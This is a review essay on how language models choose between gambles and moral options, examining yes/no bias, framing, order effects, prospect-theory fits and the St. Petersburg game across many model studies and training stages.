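A model that keeps answering "no" to yes-or-no questions could be responding to the word itself, to its position in the list of options or to its meaning, so the answers alone don't show that the model is reluctant to approve things. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three possible causes in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

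The method asks whether the model approves of an action and, separately, whether it opposes it. The score is the chance that the model supports the action in the first version minus the chance that it does so in the second. A consistent model scores 0, and one that always says "no" scores −1, because it rejects the action in the first version and supports it in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" appeared first and about −0.49 when the order was reversed. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the bias towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, measures the bias towards the last option.

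Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order. Sonnet 4.5's remaining preference between affirming and rejecting was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. So the model had favoured a word and a position, and was not generally reluctant to approve. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, had hardly any bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test, but strongly preferred the affirmative verdict (0.42) once the labels were neutral. If training for caution made models reject proposals in general, both models should have preferred to reject. But they are newer than the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, so the older models' preference for "no" may have had another cause.

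The same confusion affects a newer measure of omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to put down an injured deer. The friend waits for your permission in the first version, and will go ahead unless you stop them in the second. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so it seems to prefer inaction whatever the outcome. But inaction is always "no", so a bias towards that word would produce the same answers.

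Comparing models that say "no" to both versions with models that say "yes" to both helps to show whether a model leans towards inaction or is just inconsistent:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
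| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

The last three models show no lean towards inaction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans clearly towards action. The rates are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only cases on which AI versions of five ethical theories disagreed. Eight models said "no" to both versions of the question in about 30% of these cases, compared with 17% in a random sample.

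In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model said "no" to both versions less often. Asking the eight models to think step by step reduced their average rate of "no" to both from 30% to 14%, and raised the rate of "yes" to both from 6% to 14%. The models were still inconsistent, but on average they no longer leaned towards inaction. Since one sentence in a prompt can offset this habit, it is probably not a firm policy of caution. Lee and colleagues did not compare stages of training, so their results cannot show where the habit came from.

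### Which way later training pushes

Wang and colleagues found instruction-tuned models slightly more cautious than their base models. They also tested two models that they describe as aligned through RLHF. These scored 27.8 and 24.9 on the same financial questionnaire, both in the "average" range, and no utility function predicted their choices well. But one is a mathematics model and the other learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, so their results are not evidence of what training for harmlessness does.

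Their attempts to change models' attitudes to risk are more informative. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not make a model adopt the intended attitude. Instructions to be bold or cautious moved the questionnaire scores, but did not precisely control how far. Fine-tuning worked best. After DPO, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 matched 92.2% of a moderately risk-averse chooser's choices and 98.3% of a risk-seeking chooser's. The best possible scores were 94.3% and 99.9%, because the target choices included some randomness. Training on preferences can therefore teach either attitude, depending on the examples, and can teach boldness at least as well as caution.

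Preference tuning did not make OLMo 3 more scrupulous in moral scenarios either. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that it moved the model's choices towards the option that brought an advantage by 0.011, even when nothing was at stake. The shift is tiny and concerns temptation, not gambling, but it is another case in which ordinary preference data did not make a model more restrained.

### Telling caution from plausibility

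Mistral was tuned on example replies, and no reward model scored its answers, so raters' typicality bias could not have changed its choices at that stage. The experiment also shows that training on chat replies can affect choices between gambles. That was in doubt because Wang and colleagues had found only a weak effect in the opposite direction, from lotteries to other kinds of risk.

Both explanations fit the differences between the chatbot version of Llama and its base model, as well as GPT-4's willingness to accept a sure loss of $3,000. Paying a known amount to avoid a larger loss is cautious, and a rater might also find it sensible advice. The two explanations can describe the same training step, since developers often teach harmlessness by asking raters which reply is less harmful. In OLMo 3.1, for example, the preference for harmless options jumped when the model began training on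 pairs of better and worse replies.

Chen and colleagues' question about a manufacturer counts against a general habit of caution. The manufacturer could get a sure $3,000 by keeping its current capacity, so the safe option was also to do nothing, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both preferred to gamble on an upgrade. An account based on plausibility explains this more easily, because investing in growth can sound like good business advice. But the account fits partly because almost any answer can sound plausible in some setting, which also makes it harder to refute.

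Steady caution also fails to explain a certainty effect. A consistently cautious chooser would not switch to the larger prize when the probabilities of both options are divided by four, but text-davinci-003 mostly did when Itzhak and colleagues tested it.

Caution could produce that switch if a model had learned a simple rule such as "avoid any option that could leave you with nothing". Under this rule, the model would take the sure $3,000. In the quartered pair, both options will probably pay nothing, so the rule can't decide between them and the model might choose the larger prize. After tuning on all three traits, Mistral rejected the certain 28 every time, so it was not following a rule of always taking the guarantee. GPT-4 usually took the 28, but every other gamble on the list also guaranteed at least a small payoff, so a rule against ending up with nothing would not explain that choice.

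## Why tasks with a checkable answer turn out differently

Human ratings and cautious example replies can influence any answer a model gives, but training on checkable answers rewards a model for being right, even when most people would be wrong. A choice between a sure $3,000 and a gamble has no correct answer to check, so no such reward counters a model's tendency to pick the familiar or well-liked option. If this explanation is right, models should become more rational on questions with correct answers, while their choices between gambles should continue to resemble people's.

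### How a reward for correctness overrides habit

With the standard reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes, the rest of the training can work as in RLHF, although the model usually writes out its reasoning first, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* notes. If developers keep the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the formula for the optimum becomes

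final odds of a correct answer = starting odds × exp(1/β).

In the Linda problem, 85% of people gave the wrong answer, so a model that imitated them perfectly would be right 15% of the time. A reward for correctness would raise that to 57% at β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Ratings from people who made the same mistake at the same rate would instead lower it from 15% to about 0.5% at β = 0.5. Real raters might do better, since a right answer is easier to recognise once somebody has explained it.

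*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites studies in which base models matched or nearly matched models trained with such rewards when both had the same number of attempts at each problem. The training may mostly make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

The reward cannot act directly on a choice between gambles, but it could influence one indirectly. A model trained on thousands of probability problems may also calculate the expected value of the $4,000 gamble. If this training carries over to questions of taste, models trained to reason should move away from human-like preferences and towards expected value. If it doesn't, larger and better-trained models should keep human-like preferences, or pick up more of them from human feedback.

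### Preferences and beliefs

The main test is *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. They included a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six questions tested preferences, including attitudes to losses, unknown odds and waiting for a reward. Ten tested beliefs, including the gambler's fallacy and the mistake behind the Linda problem. Each model answered each question 100 times, and the researchers classed every answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or neither.

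| Large advanced model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The large advanced models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 percentage points more often than the older models did, and rational answers to belief questions 41 points more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two of the ten belief questions, while its successor was mostly rational on all ten. Size had similar effects within a generation. Larger models were 33 points less likely than smaller ones to answer preference questions rationally and 24 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. They also gave human-like answers to preference questions 22 points more often, but this difference was not statistically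 significant.

One preference question shows what these labels mean. The model receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a separate scenario it receives $2,000 and must either lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Anyone who cares only about the final amount has no reason to switch. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and then gambled on the loss in all 100 of their answers, as most people do. (GPT-4 had accepted a sure loss of $3,000 in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so its choice depends on the question.)

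Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both scenarios every time, which Bini and colleagues class as rational. They would have counted gambling both times as neither rational nor human-like. But expected utility theory allows either pattern, and someone who cares only about expected value would be indifferent, because every option averages $1,500. "Rational" on this question therefore means consistently cautious, so a fall in the share of rational answers is weaker evidence than a rise in the share of human-like ones.

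The models also did not always answer as people do. All four large models always gave the usual human answer to Ellsberg's question about bets on red and on black, which is to choose the known urn both times, though they may have done so only to break ties. None ever gave the usual human answer to the question about tiny probabilities, where most people prefer a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 to a sure $5, but would rather lose $5 than face a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. The six questions did not include the quartered pair of gambles, so the study did not directly test the certainty effect.

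Bini and colleagues conjecture that advanced models rely more on human feedback, which makes their preferences more human, and that more data and computing power help these models find statistical truths. Neither conjecture involves a reward for checkable answers. The study lists human feedback as part of the tuning of all 12 models, none of which belongs to the later generation of reasoning models. The results fit the account of checkable rewards but don't test it.

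Memorisation could produce the same pattern, because most of the questions come from famous papers. The literature repeats the correct answers to belief questions and explains why people miss them, while for preference questions it repeats what most people chose. A model that remembered more of this literature would therefore look more rational about beliefs and more human about preferences, regardless of what its later training had rewarded.

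The models had less to recall in two newer tasks, which six of them could take because they accept images. In a forecasting task that Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues published in 2023, the player sees a chart of a random series and predicts its next values. The smaller models, like people, expected each value to persist for longer than it did. The larger models' forecasts were close to correct for the next step, but they made the same mistake five steps ahead. In an investment task that Bose, Cordes and colleagues published in 2022, the eye-catching parts of a share-price chart, which also influence people, influenced larger models' investments more than smaller models'. Recall alone therefore probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

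### Asking a model to be rational

Instructions did little to correct the answers. Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, which raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

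For three of the preference questions, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility. It had no statistically significant effect beyond that of the short instruction. When they also tried adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes described, rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20.

Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information interfered. The summary of prospect theory may also have cued the human pattern. In Bose's 2026 test of the disease problem, gpt-oss-120B produced that pattern only when the prompt named the experiment, which is a similar hint. The weak effect of the short instruction is less surprising, because it tells the model to maximise expected utility without saying what each sum is worth to the investor, so there is still no correct answer to work out.

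### Models that outscore people

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that language models have human-like preferences. The researchers gave three psychological tasks to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and to 360 people, 120 for each task. They reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs to make recall less useful. Most of the models did better than the people and came close to the best possible play.

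All three tasks are scored. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks over 80 rounds and have to discover which two pay best. All five models did better than people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did better than people. These tasks are more like the belief questions than like a one-off choice between gambles, because the feedback shows which strategy works.

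The third task, the Cambridge Gambling Task, combines a choice that has a correct answer with one that depends on taste. Ten boxes are red or blue in a stated split, such as 6 to 4, and one hides a coin. Players guess the colour of that box and bet 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their score on the guess. The more common colour is always the better guess, and all five models chose it almost every time, while people often didn't when the split was close.

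How much to bet depends on the player's attitude to risk, and the models' bets differed widely. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%. Gemini almost always picked the right colour but scored lower than people because it bet so little. The same model had answered all ten of Bini and colleagues' belief questions rationally and five of their six preference questions as people do.

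Li and colleagues define the best strategy as always betting 95%, which maximises the expected score. With a 6 to 4 split, a 95% bet raises the score by 19% on average, but one win and one loss leave the player with less than a tenth of their starting score. A more cautious player, who maximises the expected logarithm of the score, would bet 25% with a 6 to 4 split and 75% with a 9 to 1 split. People bet about 25% when the split was close and much more when it was lopsided, so they may have been playing well by this more cautious standard.

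The tasks therefore explain much of the disagreement. Both studies found that models did well where a question had a correct answer, and Li and colleagues' measure of success counts caution as lost points. But models did not always behave like people when there was no correct answer. Two of the four Iowa decks were equally good, and people drew from them about equally often, while every model favoured one of them. The choice of models also matters, because the two that bet most boldly were reasoning models.

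### Reasoning models and gambles

Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models with conversational ones on gambles that state every payoff and probability. One choice was between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000, which is worth 4,000 on average. They correlated each model's choices with those of someone who always picks the option with the higher expected value. The correlations for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 0.86 to 1, while those for leading conversational models were below 0.5. For the 360 people in the study, the correlation was 0.14.

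Reasoning models also resembled people less than conversational models did, which is evidence against the idea that preferences simply become more human as models advance. Practice at calculation seems to carry over to gambles, as Tak and colleagues also found in a small Qwen3 model that wrote out its reasoning. The conversational models did not resemble people closely either. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices, and changing gains into losses affected conversational models more than people.

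Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models, which suggests that training in mathematics contributes to the difference. But when Ge and colleagues tested Olmo 3 after each stage of its later training, they found no systematic effect from either preference tuning or reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They suggest that the difference came from the supervised stage, in which the model learns from example replies.

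This counts against the explanation based on checkable rewards, since the training stage that supplies them made no clear difference. The model may have learned to calculate from worked solutions before the rewards began. Correctness could still matter indirectly, if developers chose those solutions because their answers were right or took them from models trained on such rewards. But the evidence favours learned calculation over the reward itself as the explanation.

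*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that instructing ordinary models to explain their thinking before making investment choices had mixed effects on their risk aversion. It generally made their choices more predictable, but also tended to make them more sensitive to the order of the options. On the paper's measure of this sensitivity, the score for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) rose from 0.17 to 2.63.

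Even reasoning models gain little when there is nothing to calculate. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions covering six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, and the models answered on a numbered scale. On a measure of bias from 0 to 1, the reasoning models scored 0.03 higher than their counterparts, a difference that could be due to chance, and more thinking did not reliably reduce the bias.

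That experiment covered a limited range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 reasoning tokens under each of Kraishan's three limits, though DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000. Most of the biases also ran in the opposite direction to human ones, which we would not expect from either imitation or human feedback. Only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in humans.

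Whether a question has a checkable answer may matter less than whether a model can turn it into a calculation. The choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 has no correct answer, but it includes all the numbers needed to calculate an expected value. A model trained on mathematics can treat it as an exam question. It can't do that as easily with a manager's decision about whether to continue a failing project.

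### Giving a model something to maximise

A matter of taste has a correct answer once someone chooses a utility function. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues used this to change how GPT-4o plays economic games in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026). They wrote 400 examples for a version whose utility function counts only its own points, and another 400 for a version that gives equal weight to its own expected points and to the points it would get if the other player acted as it does.

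All the examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one example, the first player expects the other to cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection. Cooperating is then worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points, and defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. The model reply in the training data gives this arithmetic and then the choice to cooperate.

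Lu and colleagues then tested the models on this game and two others:

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | What pure self-interest requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Returning money to someone who invested it | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Accepting 15 points out of 100, when refusing pays 10 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

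Training on a small set of examples substantially changed the choices in the game those examples covered. Describing the desired preferences in the prompt did not, and GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates. The training carried over only partly to the game about returning money, and in the third game it moved the self-interested version away from its target. That version also always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting was the better choice given its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues think the training set may have contained too many cases where cooperating first was right.

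Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved almost exactly as self-interest requires without any of this training. They hardly ever cooperated, and they accepted unequal offers. Reasoning models also maximised the stated payoffs when choosing between gambles. Neither how much to care about another player nor how much risk to take has a checkable answer, so the models seem to treat the stated points as their goal when they are given no other.

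These games involve another player, unlike lotteries, but Wang and colleagues had similar success using lotteries to teach models caution or boldness. Training can stop a model from favouring guarantees, but the developer still has to decide what it should favour instead.

### Are less biased models better decision makers?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that this decision is often overlooked. They write that mental shortcuts serve people well in many situations, so a bias can be a useful adaptation as well as an error. Removing a bias also isn't neutral, because someone has to choose what replaces it, and the best replacement may depend on a person's age, culture or circumstances.

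Prompts meant to remove biases sometimes make answers worse. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised average accuracy on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%, but lowered it from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. The paper suggests that the instructions may interfere with sound rules of thumb.

A reasoning model that always takes the higher expected value would show no certainty effect, but it would give the wrong advice to someone who needs $3,000 for the rent. A conversational model that recommended the sure sum by default would advise that person better.

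The objection is weaker when a choice conflicts with the chooser's other choices. Suppose someone has a ticket with a 25% chance of winning $3,000 and pays $1 to swap it for one with a 20% chance of $4,000. The draw for the new ticket has two stages. The first succeeds 25% of the time, and the second then gives an 80% chance of the $4,000. If the first stage succeeds, a person who shows the certainty effect will pay another $1 to exchange that 80% chance for a sure $3,000. Either way, they end up with what the original ticket would have given them, less $2 if the first stage succeeds and $1 if it fails.

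We can see the problem without deciding how cautious this person should be, because a consistently cautious person would refuse the first exchange and a consistently bold one would refuse the second. The trick works only if the seller quotes the overall odds at the start. Most people chose the 3,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game, and anyone who thought that way would never make the first exchange. Even so, an adviser whose recommendation depends on how the choice is described is a poor guide to what the user wants.

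Dentella and colleagues give the example of people preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. They answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that context matters, and that a doctor may choose the positive wording in light of the available alternatives. If so, the wording carries information, and a patient can reasonably respond to it. This defence doesn't cover a patient who knows that the two descriptions mean the same thing and still wants a different treatment depending on which is used.

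Such reversals are still large in some widely used models. Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave four risk scenarios to models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses instead of gains. Letting the models read two cards with more information about the options narrowed the gap in all six. Part of the effect may therefore come from models inferring missing facts from the wording, which would be more reasonable than reversing a choice because of the wording alone.

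## Whether the cautious answers reflect a preference at all

Explanations based on imitation, human feedback or training for caution all assume that the model has an attitude to risk. It may instead have learned only what a reasonable answer to a question about gambling looks like. On this view, a model takes the sure $3,000 because questions like this are usually followed by answers like that, and its choice is weak evidence of what it would do with a different gamble.

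We can test whether a language model's cautious answers reflect a preference without deciding whether the model wants anything. A chooser with a stable attitude to risk gives the same answer when only the wording changes, and adjusts its answer in line with that attitude when the money or odds change.

### A game with infinite expected value

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* applies this test to the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. The chance halves with each toss while the prize doubles, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value:

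½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum has no limit, so someone who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play. Yet people are rarely willing to pay more than $10 for a version with prizes half as large, as Peters (2011) notes in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*. One explanation is that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the utility of wealth is its logarithm, a person with $100 should pay up to about $7.80 for the $2 version, and a person with $10,000 up to about $14.20.

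The researchers asked 28 models for the most they would pay, told them to answer with a number only, and took the median of each model's repeated answers. The answers look much like human caution. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10 across models. At a temperature of 0, 25 did, with a median of $20. Even when the prompt told the models to calculate the expected value first, 23 gave finite bids.

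### Changing the game

The resemblance disappeared when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses. Each toss still adds $1 to the expected value, and the 2²⁰ dollar payout for throwing 20 tails adds another $1, for a total of $21. With the temperature set to 0.7, they classed 26 of the 28 models as bidding exactly this amount, though that category also includes any infinite bids.

People would probably bid less than before, because the largest prizes are gone. The drop should be tiny, since those prizes matter only if the first 20 tosses are all tails, which happens about once in a million games. The person with $10,000 and logarithmic utility would lower their limit by about a cent.

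Bidding more for the shorter game is a mistake whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, because it never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. Many models made this mistake. A median of $10 means that at least 14 models bid $10 or less for the original game, and at least 12 of those must have bid $21 or more for the shorter one. Perhaps the models gave the expected value when it was a usable number, and otherwise gave a number that sounded reasonable. A person who bids $10 because huge prizes are unlikely, or would be worth little extra to them, has the same reason to bid low for the shorter game. The models' bids for the original game matched the human answer but did not follow from such a reason.

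The sample may exaggerate how common this is, because the researchers excluded models that could not work out the game's expected value, including versions of Mistral, OLMo 2 and Llama 3. The remaining models were therefore unusually likely to calculate. The researchers also did not identify what caused the pattern.

In another version, the player has $10,000 and can play 100 times at the same price, so they can bid at most $100 a game. Thirteen models bid the full $100 at a temperature of 0.7, and 15 did so at 0. A player who did this would have a 1% to 2% chance of getting the $10,000 back. People also find gambles more attractive when they can repeat them. *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* includes the economist Paul Samuelson's story of a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, but would have accepted 100 such bets. Bidding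 more for repeated play is therefore consistent with how people behave, although staking the full $10,000 is not.

The models responded no better to wealth. When the prompt gave the player either $100 or $10,000, 13 models bid all their money or more, 10 changed their bids little or not at all, and only 5 raised their bids moderately. In other prompts, the player was a crop sorter, a nurse or an information systems manager. Only 6 of the 28 models raised their bids with each better-paid job, but this is weaker evidence, because a nurse and a manager might both reasonably pay $10.

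The study compared all these patterns with earlier research on people and did not test new participants. Its rule for the 20-toss game was also strict, since a person who bid $10 both times would not have counted as human-like.

### Base models and their tuned versions

At a temperature of 0, three Qwen3 models that had further training bid less than their base models in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in only 5. But the number of human-like responses to changes in the game rose only from 2 to 5 out of 42, and at a temperature of 0.7 it fell from 3 to 1.

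Tuning made the bids more cautious but did not reliably make the models respond to changes as people do. This comparison covered only three pairs from one model family, so it cannot show that tuning generally works this way. It does show that lower bids alone are poor evidence that a model has acquired a human attitude to risk. Asking models to imagine being human had a similarly limited effect. Across all 28 models at a temperature of 0, it raised the number of human-like responses from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 responses stayed in the same category.

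### Putting the odds into words

A stable attitude should also stay the same when words replace numbers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* by fitting prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice, to models' answers. They took 35 choices between lotteries from an earlier experiment with people and posed each choice 256 times.

The theory gives a gain of *x* dollars the value *x*^σ, and a loss of the same size the value −λ*x*^σ. A σ below 1 means that each extra dollar counts for less, and a λ above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains. It also replaces each probability *p* with a weight,

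*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ),

which equals *p* when γ is 1. The researchers added up the weighted values of each lottery and assumed that a larger gap between two lotteries made a model more likely to choose the better one. They then searched for the σ, λ and γ that best predicted its choices.

A fit counted as reliable if its predicted choice rates were off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and its pseudo-R², a measure of improvement over guessing, was at least 0.10. Five of the seven models met this standard, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion) did not.

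Even when the fit is reliable, a model that answers at random could look extremely risk averse. The formula has no separate term for randomness, so σ has to account for it. As σ approaches zero, every prize has nearly the same value and the predicted choices approach 50/50.

To replace the numbers with words, the researchers first had each model choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described by a phrase such as "likely". They took the stated probability at which the model chose each option half the time as its value for the phrase. People in an earlier study had put "likely" at 80%. The models' values for "likely" ranged from 65% for Qwen2.5 (32 billion) to 5% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion).

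The low values may reflect ambiguity aversion rather than what the models took the words to mean. A word like "likely" leaves the odds vague, so a model that prefers known probabilities might choose a stated 5% chance over a "likely" one even if it understood the word. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers then repeated the lotteries with five of the models, using phrases matched to each model's own values. The table compares the results with numbers and with phrases in both options:

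| Model | Average error in predicted choice rates | Pseudo-R² | Weight on losses (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.34 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.16 → 0.08 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.05 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.07 → 0.34 | 1.91 → 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.16 → 0.26 | 0.23 → 0.09 | 1.21 → 1.82 |

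When words replaced numbers, the theory fitted the two models that had previously failed the standard, but no longer fitted the largest one. The smallest Qwen model's weight on losses rose from almost nothing to 4, so its loss aversion measured with numbers would have been a very poor guide to its choices with words.

Some of the wording was odd, though. For Llama, "likely" replaced 30% and "almost certain" replaced 70%, so one lottery was described as likely to pay $40 and almost certain to pay $10, although it could pay only one of them. A person with stable preferences might answer such a question just as erratically. The prompts also told the models not to reason, so the results concern quick answers.

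### Order and labels

Even the labels on the options can produce what looks like a preference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study by Takemoto that asked models whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. Each question described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

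The original scenarios were unbalanced. Case 1 favoured the larger group about three times as often as Case 2 did, and favoured pets over humans about three times as often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving pets, even though it ignored who was in the road.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and asked each question in 16 ways, varying the order, labels, punctuation and small details of the instructions. Llama 3.1 (70 billion) gave the same answer all 16 times in only 12.6% of cases, and three smaller models did so in at most 1.3%. Mistral changed 10% of its choices when the two labels were swapped, but 78% when the scenarios were swapped, as it would if it usually picked whichever scenario came second.

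The models did better when one option was plainly right. In a control test, they chose between killing pedestrians and swerving to spare them, and the largest model was right 99% of the time with the "Case" labels. Its inconsistency in the dilemmas must therefore have come from something other than misunderstanding the task. Position and labels may matter most when nothing else clearly favours one option. Choices between sooner and later rewards follow a similar pattern. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), changing the labels left the choices of most of the 30 models the same at some time horizons, but several model families became less stable at others.

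These moral tests used older models, and newer ones can be much more consistent. Ge and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested were far less sensitive to order than the conversational ones. They also replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 payouts of $100 and 5 of nothing. This changed the conversational models' choices considerably and the reasoning models' choices only modestly.

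### When attitudes look stable

Other studies found that models choose more consistently. Ouyang and colleagues reported risk attitudes that were stable across tasks, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that all 12 models it tested were risk averse when choosing investments. If a model preferred investment A to B and B to C, it almost always preferred A to C. This consistency would be surprising if the models were only producing a plausible answer to each question separately.

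But the strength of these preferences depended on details that should not matter. Adding a third, clearly worse investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one position. That is the right way to measure an underlying attitude, but when a user asks only once, position still affects the answer. These models seem to have real preferences between clearly different investments, but not reliable ones between similar investments.

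Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and recorded the amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure option. They then changed the order and answer format, reworded the question in 37 ways, and added 31 sentences that should have made no difference. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens, depending on whether the sure amounts were shown all together or one at a time.

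The first three models consistently followed expected value rather than caution, switching options almost exactly where the other option's expected value became higher. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate, and a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. Older models usually calculated the expected value too, but more often based their choice on the story instead. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

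Even the calculating models chose cautiously in one realistic scenario, which involved investing teachers' pension savings. A learned answer style would explain this well, because much writing about pensions recommends prudence. But prudence may also be the right choice, since a shortfall can hurt pensioners more than a surplus helps them. A sample reply from Opus 5 included that reason, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

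Some differences between answers to different questions are also reasonable, because a person can consistently be more careful with other people's money than with their own. In the token game, Opus 5 gave up the gamble for about 8 tokens when choosing for a person and about 9 when choosing for itself.

### What a test has to vary

Researchers cannot distinguish a preference from a learned answer style just by rewording the $3,000 question, because a model that had learned to "take the sure thing" would give the same answer to every version. They also have to vary the sure amount. That model would still take the guarantee if it fell to $500, whereas one that maximised expected value would refuse anything below $3,200. A cautious chooser whose utility is the square root of the amount would refuse anything below $2,560.

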